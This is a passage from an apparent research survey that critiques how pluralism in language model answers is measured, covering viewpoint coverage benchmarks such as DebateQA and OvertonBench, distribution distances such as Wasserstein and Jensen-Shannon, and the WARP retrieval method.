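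The training reward is the sum of three terms: coverage, the share of the answer's viewpoints that are distinct from one another, and a small bonus for correct formatting. It has no term for validity, so it doesn't penalize a viewpoint that nobody holds unless that viewpoint repeats another. Training increased coverage. A model with 3 billion parameters scored an average of 27 out of 100 when the researchers told it to give several perspectives, and 47 after training, without that instruction.

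### Where the list comes from

An answer can't get credit for a viewpoint missing from the list, so the source of the list matters as much as the formula.

**Lists that models write.** Sorensen and colleagues suggested using existing collections of human values to test whether a model presents all reasonable answers. Fu and colleagues did this with ValuePrism, a collection of perspectives on everyday situations that a model wrote and people reviewed. Reviewers can remove bad perspectives from such a list, but perspectives the model left out will still be missing.

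In *DEBATEQA*, Xu, Qi and colleagues (2026) collected three to five web pages for each of 2,941 debatable questions, from domains such as .edu, .org and .gov. GPT-4 extracted the viewpoints from these pages and wrote an explanation of each. Three annotators checked the results, and the researchers removed 767 entries that at least two annotators found substandard. The resulting lists can't include a viewpoint that appears only on personal blogs or in conversation. Xu and colleagues warn that the lists probably underrepresent marginalised, non-Western and dissenting views. Annotators also removed viewpoints they considered unethical, such as arguments for racial segregation based on racial superiority.

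Some entries overlap. On the question of whether birth order influences personality, one entry is that it has no meaningful effect on the "Big Five" personality traits, and another is that it has no effect on four of those five. An answer that makes the first claim more or less makes the second too.

DebateQA doesn't count matches. A small language model receives the answer with a request to restate it, and the researchers calculate how well the model then predicts the text of each entry on the list. The measure is perplexity, which is 1 for a perfect prediction and higher for worse ones. For a question with n entries,

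score = Σ perplexity(entry i, given the answer),

where the sum runs from 1 to n and a lower score is better. The published scores don't seem to be sums, though. GPT-4o scored 3.07, but the number of entries that annotators removed implies nearly four entries per question, each of which would add at least 1. The scores may be averages over the entries. In either case they aren't shares, so a score of 3.07 doesn't tell a reader how many viewpoints the answer left out.

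The scores also correlate strongly with answer length. Across the twelve models Xu and colleagues tested, the rank correlation between average length and score was 0.97, where 1 means the two rankings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated. GPT-4o wrote the longest answers and scored best, while the smallest model wrote the shortest and scored worst. Longer answers have room for more viewpoints, so this correlation doesn't prove the metric wrong. The metric's rankings also agreed well with those of human raters (0.825). But without a measure of validity, we can't tell how much of the extra length was padding.

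The choice of sources can also give some systems an advantage. Xu and colleagues found that all five models scored slightly better when they could consult only pages from the trusted domains instead of the whole web. They attribute the improvement to the quality of the sources, but the reference set came from the same domains, so some improvement was likely regardless of their quality.

A list of viewpoints can come from a debate website such as Kialo, whose users have already divided many debates into separate arguments. PERSPECTRA builds on Kialo, and Nie and colleagues say that BERDS, Chen and Choi's 2025 benchmark on retrieving diverse perspectives, does too. Kialo files arguments as pro or con, so a list based on it has no natural place for the view that the question is badly posed or that a third option is better.

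**Lists from online discussions.** *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (Mundada, Surana and colleagues, 2026) uses about 1,200 Reddit threads from three communities: one on economics, one on politics, and one where people ask whether they were in the wrong in a personal conflict. Its method, PluralEval, splits comments into single opinions, groups similar ones and summarises each group as a viewpoint. A language model then judges whether an answer expresses each viewpoint.

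The resulting list includes unpopular opinions that official websites would never publish. But it is limited to what people posted in the thread, and one of the paper's peer reviewers pointed out that Reddit's users are disproportionately male.

The judge was also too lenient. Two annotators checked 100 of its decisions, balanced across classes, and agreed with 80% of them. Most of the errors came from accepting an opinion that was on the same topic but subtly different. If the judge accepted 50 of the 100 pairs and all 20 errors were of this kind, 40% of its matches were wrong, and a measured coverage of 50% could actually be 30%. Mundada and colleagues reply that the leniency applies to every model, so comparisons between models still hold. That is reasonable if the answers are similar in style, but a vague answer that touches on many topics probably gains more from leniency than a precise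 one.

**Lists from clusters of sentences.** *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (Majer, Šnajder and Tutek, 2026) built its lists of viewpoints from reviews on Goodreads, a website for readers. A program split 1,000 reviews of a book into sentences and grouped those with similar embeddings. It discarded sentences that fitted no group, so the list can't include an opinion that only one reader had. Some groups mixed opposite feelings about the same topic, a weakness of embeddings that Agrawal and colleagues had pointed out. An answer that matches such a group may therefore give only one side.

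Whatever the source of the list, a single percentage doesn't show which viewpoints are missing. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) criticises earlier coverage studies for not discussing which topics models leave out and the consequences of leaving them out. In the bar example, an answer with 80% coverage might have left out drunk driving or the bars' lost income, and these omissions would matter to different people.

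### OvertonBench: asking the people who hold the views

Researchers can ask the people who hold a viewpoint whether an answer includes it, instead of having others judge. Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* with a sample of 1,208 people that matched the US population in age, gender, ethnicity and political party. Their benchmark, OvertonBench, has 60 questions, of which 15 are political and 45 are about subjects such as work, religion and family.

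Each participant received three questions at random and did three things for each:

1. They wrote a short statement of their own view.
2. They read answers by eight models and rated how well each one represented their perspective, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (fully).
3. They voted on at least ten statements by other participants, choosing agree, disagree or neutral.

Participants gave 28,992 ratings. A clustering program then grouped participants who had voted alike, using the number of groups that best separated them. Each group counts as one viewpoint. An answer covers a group's viewpoint if the group's average rating of the answer is at least 4, which means "mostly represented". The model's score is its average coverage over all questions.

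The paper also defines coverage by whether a majority of the people with a viewpoint feel represented. This rule and the one based on the average rating can give different results. If three members of a group rate an answer 5 and two rate it 1, most of them feel fully represented, but the average is only 3.4, which is too low for the answer to count as covering their view. Changing the threshold hardly affected the ranking of the models.

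The 1,208 participants answered three questions each, so each question had about 60 participants. A viewpoint that 1% of Americans hold therefore has a 55% chance of not appearing in a question's sample. The list also excludes views found only outside the United States. People who vote alike may have different reasons, so a single group can contain several viewpoints in the sense used here.

#### Counting viewpoints equally or by their size

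Poole-Dayan and colleagues also calculate a weighted score, in which each viewpoint counts in proportion to the share of participants who hold it. In their example, they found six viewpoints on whether the government should impose stricter gun control or protect broad gun rights. About 61% of participants wanted stricter laws to reduce violence, and about 5% held a mixed position that accepted some regulation but affirmed gun rights. The first row of the table shows this example, and the other two rows apply the same rule.

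| Viewpoints the answer covers | Unweighted score | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter laws and the mixed position | 2/6 = 0.33 | 0.66 |
| Stricter laws only | 1/6 = 0.17 | 0.61 |
| The other four | 4/6 = 0.67 | 0.34 |

The weighted score drops only slightly when an answer omits rare views, which is useful when there are many of them. It is also fairly high for an answer that presents only the majority's view. Neither version measures whether the answer indicates how common each view is.

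#### Results

The eight models had unweighted scores between 0.35 and 0.41. For comparison, the researchers calculated the score a model would get if each of its answers covered only one viewpoint. They also calculated a combined score for all eight models, counting a viewpoint as covered if at least one model's answer covered it.

| | Unweighted | Weighted |
|---|---|---|
| One viewpoint per question | 0.169 | |
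| Only the largest viewpoint per question | | 0.524 |
| Average of the eight models | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| All eight models pooled | 0.687 | 0.768 |

A single viewpoint scores 0.169, which implies about six viewpoints per question, so a typical answer covered a little more than two. Even together, the eight answers missed almost a third of the viewpoints.

On the weighted measure, seven of the eight models scored below 0.524, the score of an answer that satisfied only the largest group. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that ratings within large groups are noisier, since people who share a view don't always agree on whether an answer represents it.

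Group size also matters because chance makes small groups easier to cover with an answer that falls slightly short. Suppose that in every group, the chances that a member rates an answer 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 are 5%, 15%, 20%, 35% and 25%, which gives an expected rating of 3.6. A group of 37 people, about 61% of 60, will reach an average of 4 only about 2% of the time. A group of three, 5% of 60, will reach it 39% of the time. This effect could explain part of the models' poor performance on the largest group. It probably also inflates the pooled score, because each small group has eight chances to reach the threshold by luck.

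The ranking of the models depends on the questions. DeepSeek V3 had the highest score overall but the lowest on the 15 political questions. OpenAI's o4-mini was first on the political questions but had the lowest weighted score on the others. In an earlier version of the study, with 100 participants and 30 questions, o4-mini was first overall. Coverage differs from political neutrality, since raters tended to see models with higher coverage as more politically slanted. The models are from 2024 and 2025, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones.

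### Replacing the participants with a model

Collecting new ratings from people for every new model is slow and expensive, so Poole-Dayan and colleagues tested whether Gemini 2.5 Pro could predict the ratings on the 15 political questions. For each participant, Gemini received the person's written statement and their ratings of other models' answers to the same question. It then predicted how the person would rate one more answer.

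Gemini's predictions were off by 0.66 points on average. Predictions made by averaging the person's other seven ratings were off by 0.70. So most of the accuracy comes from knowing how the person rated similar answers, and only a little from Gemini's reading of the new answer.

The paper's main evidence for the automated judge is a rank correlation of 0.88 with the human scores. To get this figure, the researchers replaced one model's human ratings with Gemini's predictions, ranked all eight models again, and compared the new ranking with the original. They repeated this for each model and took the average. But seven of the eight models keep their human ratings every time, so the two rankings are bound to be similar. If the eighth model moved to a random place in the ranking, the correlation would still be 0.84 on average. (Moving one model by d places changes the sum of squared rank differences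 by d² + d, which averages 13.1 for eight models. The correlation is then 1 − 6 × 13.1/504.)

The paper also reports each model's predicted score, which allows a harder test. Ranking the eight models by predicted score alone gives a correlation of only 0.26 with the human ranking, mainly because Gemini ranked Claude 3.7 Sonnet first and people ranked it seventh. Without Claude, the correlation is 0.68. The human scores range only from 0.22 to 0.36, so even a good judge would get some of the order wrong. Still, these results don't support using the judge to choose between models of similar quality, although Poole-Dayan and colleagues propose it as a first filter before a study with people.

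Predicting ratings is an attempt to measure whether people feel represented. Most automated measures test only whether the answer includes the viewpoint. In the reward that Fu and colleagues used, for example, a viewpoint on the list counts as covered if a sentence in the answer is similar enough to it. An answer could pass with "Some residents say that early closing would help them sleep, but this concern is exaggerated." Because that sentence dismisses the residents' viewpoint, they would probably not give the answer a 4 out of 5.

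### One answer or many

Lake and colleagues (2024) found that an assistant's answers were more alike than the raw model's but also longer, and that a single answer could contain what the raw model would have spread over several. In that case, a user who reads only one answer would lose little.

For their yes-or-no questions, though, the list has only two viewpoints. Poole-Dayan and colleagues object that such questions are unrealistic. Their own results, from lists of about six viewpoints, are much less encouraging, with the average answer covering 39% of the list. The two findings are compatible, because an answer that includes both stances may still omit most viewpoints.

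A large number of answers doesn't necessarily solve the problem either. Majer and colleagues had five models write 100 reviews of each of 100 books and measured their coverage at two levels. The lower level is the groups of similar sentences described above. For the higher level, they sorted each book's reviews into five types, based on the combination of sentence groups in each review. The table shows the results when the models wrote each review in the role of a different person.

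| Source of the reviews | Sentence groups covered | Types of review covered |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 | 97.9% | 33.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.2% | 38.4% |
| OLMo2 1B | 75.6% | 39.5% |
| OLMo2 7B | 69.1% | 44.4% |
| GPT 4.1 | 65.5% | 50.4% |
| People | | 97.6% |

The Gemini and GPT models were small versions. Gemini's reviews mentioned almost everything that readers mention, but they combined these points in only one or two of the five ways. The order of the models is exactly reversed between the two columns, so the model that scores best at one level scores worst at the other. The higher level may not measure only opinions. It depends on how many sentences of each kind a review contains, so it may also reflect differences in the length of people's reviews.

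Assigning roles increased the coverage of sentence groups for all five models, from 71.8% to 97.9% for Gemini. But raising the temperature increased it more than assigning roles did for the two OLMo models.

### When the user has already given an opinion

Most of these tests ask neutral questions, but real users often reveal what they think. Mundada and colleagues found that coverage on PluralEval falls when the question includes the user's belief. The models leave out opposing views in particular. This is a form of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user. For this test, the researchers used threads with many contradictory viewpoints and counted every viewpoint a model mentioned across several answers to the same question. A user who reads only one of those answers would usually see fewer viewpoints.

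*From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) argues that a model can seem pluralistic in a test and still fail the people who use it. If a supporter of closing bars early hears mainly about sleep, and a bar owner hears mainly about lost income, the model has presented both views overall, but each user has heard mainly their own.

A user's stated belief also makes models worse at judging which opinions are popular. In another test, Mundada and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 pairs of opinions from the community about personal conflicts and asked which had received more votes on Reddit. The opinions in each pair differed by at least ten votes. GPT-4.1 chose correctly 77.4% of the time when the question was neutral and 71.2% when it included a user's belief.

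## Comparing an answer with the opinions of a population

An answer can cover every viewpoint and still give a false idea of how popular each one is. To measure that error, a researcher needs to know what share of a named group of people holds each opinion. These shares are the population distribution. The researcher compares them with the shares of the same opinions in the answer, or in the documents behind it. A distance expresses the difference between the two distributions as one number, which is 0 if they are identical. Three distances are commonly used, and the choice of distance can change which of two answers is closer to the population.

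### Three distances

Let pᵢ be the share of the population that holds opinion i, and qᵢ the share of that opinion in the answer. Total variation is half the sum of the differences:

TV = ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|.

It equals the share of opinions that would have to change for the distributions to match, so it runs from 0 to 1.

Jensen-Shannon divergence compares both distributions with their average, mᵢ = (pᵢ + qᵢ)/2:

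JS = ½ Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ/mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ log₂(qᵢ/mᵢ),

where a term with a share of 0 counts as 0. With base-2 logarithms the result is in bits and also runs from 0 to 1. Because the formula uses ratios, a rise from 10% to 50% counts for more than a rise from 50% to 90%. Published figures aren't always comparable. Some researchers use natural logarithms, and some report the square root of the divergence, which *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) calls the Jensen-Shannon distance.

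Wasserstein-1 distance, or earth mover's distance, requires opinions that lie on a scale. It is the least total movement (share moved times distance) that turns one distribution into the other. On a single scale there is a short formula for it. If the positions are s₁ < s₂ < … < s_m, and F_P(sᵢ) and F_Q(sᵢ) are the shares of the population and of the answer at or below sᵢ, then

W₁ = Σ |F_P(sᵢ) − F_Q(sᵢ)| · (sᵢ₊₁ − sᵢ),

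where the sum runs from i = 1 to m − 1. The formula works because any surplus at or below one position has to cross the gap to the next. On the seven-step sentiment scale, the largest possible value is 60 points.

### An example in which they disagree

Suppose 40% of a hotel's guests score it −20, 10% score it 0 and 50% score it +20. Two sets of retrieved reviews both leave out the unhappy guests. Set A has delighted guests in their place, and set B has indifferent ones.

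| | −20 | 0 | +20 | Total variation | Jensen-Shannon | Wasserstein-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 40% | 10% | 50% | | | |
| Set A | 0% | 10% | 90% | 0.4 | 0.242 bits | 16 |
| Set B | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0.4 | 0.305 bits | 8 |

For set A, the cumulative shares differ from the population's by 0.4 at both −20 and 0. Each difference spans 20 points, so the distance is 0.4 × 20 + 0.4 × 20 = 16. For set B, the cumulative shares differ only at −20, and the distance is 8. Jensen-Shannon divergence is smaller for set A because A nearly doubles a large group, while B makes a small group five times as large.

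If the numbers measure how guests feel, Wasserstein-1 is right to place set A farther from the population than set B. The average score is 2 in the population, 10 in set B and 18 in set A, so a traveller who relies on set A will be more disappointed. When all the movement goes in one direction, as it does here, the distance equals the difference between the averages. In other cases it can be larger. For example, a set of purely neutral reviews has the same average as a population with half its guests at −20 and half at +20, but the distance between them is 20 points.

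Now suppose the three columns stand for guests' main complaints: noise, towels and price. These have no natural order, so Wasserstein-1 would depend on an arbitrary column order. Swapping the last two columns would change the distances to 8 for set A and 16 for set B, while total variation and Jensen-Shannon divergence would stay the same. Total variation suits a researcher who considers every misplaced opinion equally bad. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) describes it as the special case of Wasserstein distance in which all categories are equally far apart. Jensen-Shannon divergence is better for a researcher who mainly wants to avoid making a rare complaint look common.

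Majer and colleagues used Jensen-Shannon divergence to compare book reviews, which suits their data because their groups of similar sentences have no order. They found that models underrepresented the rarer groups, even when a model's reviews covered nearly all the groups at least once.

*Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) combines the Wasserstein and Jensen-Shannon distances into one score with equal weights. The combined score is convenient, but in a case like the hotel example it would not show that the two distances disagree.

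Wasserstein-1 also depends on the spacing between points on the scale. The formula allows uneven gaps, and *ChronoCulture* (2026) uses this general form for survey questions. If a researcher judged a neutral review to be closer to praise than to complaint and moved it from 0 to +10, set B's distance would rise from 8 to 12, while set A's would stay at 16.

None of the three distances shows that both sets omit every unhappy guest. Wu and Bodhwani give a similar example, in which 70%, 20% and 10% of people choose each of three answers and a model predicts 70%, 30% and 0%. The total variation distance is only 0.1, although the model predicts that nobody holds a view that 10% of people hold. An evaluation therefore needs a coverage score as well as a distance.

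### Where the method comes from

Researchers first used these distances to compare models with opinion polls. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) gave nine early models OpinionQA, a set of 1,498 questions from the Pew Research Center's American surveys. They compared the probabilities a model gave to the answer options with the shares of Americans who chose them, using Wasserstein-1 because most of the questions have ordered options. If everyone answers "A great deal", Wasserstein-1 is smaller for a model that always picks "A fair amount" than for one that always picks "Not at all", while total variation is 1 for both.

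With N options numbered 1 to N, their score for agreement is the average over all questions of

1 − W₁/(N − 1).

On most topics, the models agreed with the American public about as much as Democrats and Republicans agree on climate change. *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (2023) introduced GlobalOpinionQA, a collection for comparing models' answers with those of people in different countries, and used Jensen-Shannon distance to make the comparison.

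The two traditions raise the question of whether the choice of distance changes the results. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Demographic Pluralism*, classified 59.3% of GlobalOpinionQA's questions as ordered. They compared several ways to estimate a country's opinions, using Jensen-Shannon distance, Wasserstein-1, and a hybrid that applied Wasserstein-1 only to the ordered questions. The main advantages of their own method remained under all three measures.

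The ranking of two methods, Prompts to Proxies and Modular Pluralism, depended on the distance measure. Prompts to Proxies learns from survey data how to weight a pool of simulated people, while Modular Pluralism averages models trained on texts from different communities. On three of four language models, Prompts to Proxies was closer to the surveys than Modular Pluralism by Wasserstein-1 distance, but further away by the hybrid distance. With Phi-3.5, for example, Prompts to Proxies had a Wasserstein-1 distance of 0.178, compared with 0.197 for Modular Pluralism, but a hybrid distance of 0.313, compared with 0.244. The hybrid deserves more trust here because plain Wasserstein-1 treats unordered options as if they formed a scale.

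### Distances in the seller-forum study

Agrawal and colleagues applied the idea to retrieved documents. They argue that an ideal system for questions of opinion would minimise the sum of three terms:

L = W₂(P_pop, P_ret) + α · W₂(P_pop, P_reader) + β · max Δ_g.

W₂ is similar to Wasserstein-1 but squares the length of each move, so longer moves count more. The first term is the distance between the opinions in the population and those in the retrieved documents. The second term instead uses the distribution of opinions that a reader would infer from the finished answer. The third term is the largest of the distances Δ_g, which the researcher calculates separately for each group of people, such as new and experienced sellers. The weights α and β determine how much the second and third terms count.

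Agrawal and colleagues say that current search systems can't minimise this sum directly. Their enriched index, which splits posts by topic and adds labels for sentiment, is only an attempt to reduce the first term. They tested it by measuring the Wasserstein-1 distance between the sentiment of 20 retrieved documents and that of the whole collection:

| Collection | Raw index | Enriched index | Reduction |
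|---|---|---|---|
| Seller forums | 8.87 | 7.24 | 18% |
| Hotel in Las Vegas | 15.31 | 9.17 | 40% |
| Hotel in Bangkok | 19.15 | 14.54 | 24% |
| Hotel in Honolulu | 12.88 | 6.75 | 48% |

For the forums, they report statistically significant reductions at 10, 40 and 60 documents, but not at the 20 used in the table.

Better relevance may explain much of the forum result, as it may for the spread of sentiment. Suppose that off-topic posts count as neutral and that the on-topic posts mirror the population perfectly. If m is the share of posts that are on topic, the distance is then

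W₁ = (1 − m) · a,

where a is the population's average strength of feeling, ignoring whether it is positive or negative. On the forums, m rose from 24.8% to 35.4%. That alone would cut the distance by 14%, out of the 18% observed. The hotels fit this explanation less well. Honolulu had the smallest rise in relevance and the largest reduction in distance, so the enriched index probably did find a more representative mix of opinions there.

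### How WARP selects documents

Thakur and colleagues went further and made the distance itself the rule for choosing documents. The target is the distribution of sentiment among all the documents in the collection that discuss a topic. The basic version of their method then works as follows:

1. An ordinary search returns 200 candidates.
2. The program keeps the candidates that discuss the topic.
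3. For each one, it calculates how far the selected set would be from the target if it added that document.
4. It adds the document that gives the smallest distance. In a tie, the one more relevant to the question wins.
5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 until it has 20 documents.

This is a greedy algorithm, which makes the best choice at each step and never undoes an earlier one. With the hotel example as its target, it might start with a review at +20. Adding one at −20 then reduces the distance to 2. A third review of any kind raises the distance to at least 4.7, because shares in multiples of one third fit the target badly. After ten reviews, the set has four at −20, one at 0 and five at +20, and the distance is 0. The method reaches this set however it breaks ties, if there are enough candidates of each kind.

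The basic version struggles when few candidates are on topic, so Thakur and colleagues built alternatives. One skips the filter in step 2 and gives each candidate a score that blends its relevance to the question with the improvement in distance:

score = λ · relevance + (1 − λ) · (reduction in W₁ / current W₁).

Another version divides the 20 places among the sentiment steps in proportion to the target, then finds the best assignment of candidates to places all at once. The basic version can also run after an extra search for on-topic documents that ranked too low the first time, starting with those that express the strongest feelings.

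### What WARP achieved

The researchers tested these methods on about 8,000 documents from seller forums, 14,000 hotel reviews from Yelp and 13,000 car reviews from the OpinRank collection. They wrote six questions for each of 26 topics, 156 in all. The table shows the average distance from the target for 20 documents, with the share of on-topic documents in brackets.

| Method | Forums | Hotels | Cars |
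|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary search | 10.33 (43%) | 13.60 (40%) | 13.33 (27%) |
| Selection for varied sentiment | 11.69 (41%) | 5.63 (79%) | 7.38 (69%) |
| Greedy, Jensen-Shannon | 8.87 (51%) | 3.00 (94%) | 4.54 (86%) |
| Greedy, Wasserstein-1 | 8.84 (51%) | 2.76 (94%) | 4.14 (86%) |
| Same, after an extra search | 8.59 (64%) | 1.52 (99%) | 4.14 (86%) |
| Blend with relevance | 5.86 (45%) | 4.02 (19%) | 3.41 (22%) |
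| Places in proportion | 5.71 (44%) | 2.52 (92%) | 3.87 (83%) |

The paper's main claim is that the distance fell by at least 43%, which is the result for the blended method on the forums. The greedy method cut the distance by 80% for hotels and 69% for cars.

The forum figure is not robust. An appendix compares the methods question by question on 24 of the 36 forum questions, which cover only four topics. There, the blended method reduced the distance by 20% and the greedy method by 59%, compared with 43% and 14% in the main results. Thakur and colleagues attribute the difference to how the two calculations weight the questions. For hotels and cars, the greedy method's figures barely change.

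The blended method achieves low distances, but it also selects few relevant documents. For hotels and cars, about four in five of its selections don't discuss the topic. Thakur and colleagues explain that on the forums, the method needs a large pool of candidates to find posts about other topics that fill gaps in the distribution. For example, if there are too few negative posts about brand stores, it might select an angry post about coupons. This would lower the distance without telling the reader anything more about brand stores.

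The choice of questions also favours the new methods. Of the six questions for each topic, two ask for only one side, such as "What are the biggest complaints about the pool?" An ordinary search that returns complaints gives the user what they asked for, but its results are far from the target, which also includes all the praise. Two more questions compare groups, such as families and solo guests, although the target combines everyone. Only the remaining two simply ask what people think.

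### The gain over Jensen-Shannon

The two greedy rows in the table differ only in the distance that the algorithm minimises. Both methods found the same share of on-topic documents, so comparing them is a fair test of whether the order of the scale matters. Wasserstein-1 reduced the result from 3.00 to 2.76 (8.0%) for hotels and from 4.54 to 4.14 (8.8%) for cars. The paper gives 8.7% and 9.7%, which are the same differences divided by the smaller number. On the forums the two methods were practically equal.

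A method that minimises Wasserstein-1 should do well when it is also scored by Wasserstein-1. The table doesn't show which method would do better by Jensen-Shannon divergence. In the blended version, which doesn't filter by topic, the Jensen-Shannon method came closer to the target (for hotels, 2.51 compared with 4.02). Thakur and colleagues attribute this to its larger share of on-topic documents, 38% compared with 19%.

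Relevance matters more than the choice of distance measure. Keeping only on-topic hotel reviews and ranking them as before reduced the distance from 13.60 to 7.38, which is more than half of the greedy method's total improvement.

### The check against star ratings

The same language model produced the labels for the target and for the retrieved documents. If the model had a consistent bias, the method could match the biased labels perfectly and still misrepresent the reviewers. Thakur and colleagues therefore built a second target for each of the ten hotel topics from guests' star ratings. The two targets differed by 2.88 points on average, and by 4.90 for shuttle service, the topic with the largest difference.

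They then used the triangle inequality, the rule that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. The greedy method's documents lay 2.76 from the original target, so they can't be more than 2.76 + 2.88 = 5.64 from the star-based target. The documents from ordinary search can't be closer to it than 13.60 − 2.88 = 10.72. Even in the worst case, the greedy method's documents would be 47% closer to the star-based target than those from ordinary search.

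But only the target in this calculation comes from the stars. The retrieved reviews still use the language model's labels. If replacing those labels with stars also moved each set by 2.88 points, the worst case would be 8.5 for the greedy method and 7.8 for ordinary search, and the guarantee would no longer hold. The errors are unlikely to combine this way, and the labels agree well with the stars overall. Scoring the retrieved reviews by their own stars would be a more direct test, but still an imperfect one, since a guest's stars rate the whole stay and the target may concern only the pool.

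### The noise floor

A distance of 0 is the wrong standard for a small set of documents. Suppose that half the population is at −20 and half at +20, and someone draws 20 documents at random. Often the draw will be 9 to 11 or 8 to 12 instead of 10 to 10. Each document too many on one side adds 2 points to the distance. On average, such a perfectly fair draw lies about 3.5 points from the population:

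| Documents drawn | Average distance from the population |
|---|---|
| 5 | 7.5 |
| 10 | 4.9 |
| 20 | 3.5 |
| 100 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 0.5 |

The error shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of documents. *Statistical Aspects of Wasserstein Distances* (2018) derives this rate for distributions on a line. The floor is lower when people agree more, and it is 0 if everyone holds the same opinion.

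If opinions about the hotel topics were split in this way, drawing on-topic reviews at random would reduce the distance from 13.60 to about 3.5, or by 74%. The greedy method reduces it by 80%, which looks less impressive beside that figure. It can go below the floor because it picks documents by their labels, but the extra precision applies only to the labels. A random draw also tends to reflect the reasons people give and the kinds of guests who give them, which the greedy method doesn't select for.

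The target is noisy too, because researchers estimate it from a sample. Thakur and colleagues found that a target based on 50 on-topic documents was on average less than 3 points from the full target, and one based on 100 was less than 2 points away. With survey data, the noise is greatest for small groups. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a group with 15 respondents gives a much less stable distribution than one with 350, and resamples each group's answers 1,000 times to calculate a range for every distance.

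Disagreement between people can also set a floor for the difference to expect between people and models. *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration* (2025) compared the labels that people and models gave to political speeches. The total variation between the people and a group of models was 0.49, which looks high but is close to the 0.45 between two groups of the people.

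### Whether the target is the right one

All these calculations assume that the target is accurate. Reviews and forum posts come from people who chose to write them, and Thakur and colleagues acknowledge that people with strong feelings write more often. Suppose that 40% of guests are unhappy and are twice as likely as the others to post a review. Then 57% of the reviews will be negative. A summary that matches the reviews perfectly will overstate the complaints by 17 percentage points, or about 7 points of distance if opinions lie at −20 and +20. Collecting more reviews won't correct this bias. Thakur and colleagues warn that matching a biased sample accurately can give the sample false authority. Their method works with any target, so an operator with a proper survey of guests could use that instead.

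The evaluator also has to choose which population to compare the answer with. A hotel's guests, its business travellers and people who considered it but booked elsewhere are different populations. Sometimes no single answer can match the opinions of every population. Santurkar and colleagues give the example of Democrats and Republicans on abortion.

Opinions also change over time. Agrawal and colleagues describe a new policy that causes an immediate backlash before people get used to it. A target that pools posts from both periods doesn't accurately describe either one. For example, if a hotel replaced its windows and the share of reviews complaining about noise fell from 40% to 10%, pooling equal numbers of old and new reviews would give 25%. Surveys have the same problem, which *ChronoCulture* examines with pairs of prompts that ask a model for the distribution of answers in an earlier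 and a later period.

A single scale can't represent several issues at once either, and using a separate scale for each issue misses how opinions combine. At one hotel, half the guests might love the rooms and hate the food, while the other half feel the opposite. At another, half might love both and half hate both. Each issue splits 50–50 at both hotels, so separate scales can't tell the hotels apart, even though nobody at the first one likes both. Measuring combinations requires far more data. *Statistical optimal transport* (2024) shows that as the sample grows, the sampling error in Wasserstein distance shrinks much more slowly when there are more dimensions. Halving the error takes four times as many documents with one scale, but can take 64 times as many with six.

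Even on a single scale, the distance compares feelings, not viewpoints. Replacing complaints about noise with equally angry complaints about towels would not change the distance.

Finally, errors about different groups can cancel out. Wu and Bodhwani imagine two groups of equal size. In one, 80% of people choose option A, and in the other, 20% do. A model that swaps the two percentages still correctly predicts 50% overall. The total variation distance between its predictions and people's actual answers is 0 for the whole population but 0.6 for each group.

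The third term in Agrawal and colleagues' sum would detect this, but they didn't calculate it. Instead, they counted how many categories of seller appeared among the retrieved posts. With the enriched index, the share of business-size categories that appeared fell from 78% to 68%, and the share of experience levels fell from 81% to 76%. Among on-topic posts alone, the share rose from 43% to 47% for business size and from 41% to 53% for experience level. A category counts even if only one post comes from it, so these figures don't measure whether the search represented small sellers' opinions accurately.

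The third term would also be noisy. If only two of the 20 documents come from a group that is evenly split between −20 and +20, a fair draw would lie 10 points from the group's opinions on average. Since the term is the largest distance for any group, it would tend to be the smallest group's distance even when the search was fair to every group.

### Fringe views and popular ones

A system that aims to reflect all opinions might spread extreme or harmful ones. Agrawal and colleagues reply that their goal is to represent opinions in proportion to how common they are, not to amplify them equally. They add that hiding opinions is also a problem, because users can't check what a system has left out. They don't claim that this removes the risk, and call for more safeguards where the stakes are high.

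Their reply works only if the collection represents people in proportion to their numbers. If 1% of sellers write 10% of the posts, a system that reflects the posts gives those sellers' views ten times the weight they would have if every seller counted equally.

With an unbiased collection, the greater danger may be that minimising the distance can exclude the small minorities that proportional reporting is supposed to protect. One document out of 20 is 5% of the set. If nearly everyone agrees and fewer than 2.5% of people hold an extreme view, a set without that view is closer to the target than a set that includes it once. With five documents, the limit rises to 10%.

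Thakur and colleagues propose a safety filter that removes harmful opinions from both the target and the candidates before selection. This keeps such opinions out of the answer, but it also changes the shares of the remaining opinions. If a filter removes 10% of the posts, an opinion found in 45% of the original posts makes up half of what is left. Unless the answer mentions the filter, readers will get the wrong percentage without knowing that anything is missing. Agrawal and colleagues criticise this kind of hidden exclusion.

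A different objection is that proportional reporting treats popularity as a reason to believe something. Santurkar and colleagues note that matching a group's opinions isn't always desirable, for example when the opinions are racist. They present their measure as a way to examine models, not as a score to maximise. Wu and Bodhwani likewise separate describing what people believe from deciding what a system should do about it. They consider it defensible for a public debate tool to deliberately emphasise neglected arguments, as long as its designers say that it does.

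The objection is weak when someone asks what guests think of a hotel, because the question is about popularity. It is stronger when someone asks whether bars should close at midnight. If 5% of residents make the best argument, giving it 5% of the space would be a poor way to help the reader decide. An answer could state the percentage of residents who hold each opinion and give each argument as much space as it takes to explain. But a researcher who estimated the shares from the space given to each opinion would find a large distance between the answer and the population, even though every percentage in the answer was correct.

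## Counting the types of evidence behind the opinions

Two answers can state the same opinions and give each the same space, but support them with different types of evidence. Suppose both say that residents want bars to close at midnight because of the noise. One quotes a man who lives above a bar, and the other cites a year of police records. Metrics based on stances, viewpoints or shares would give both answers the same score. But a reader of the first learns what the noise is like to live with, while a reader of the second learns how often people complain about it.

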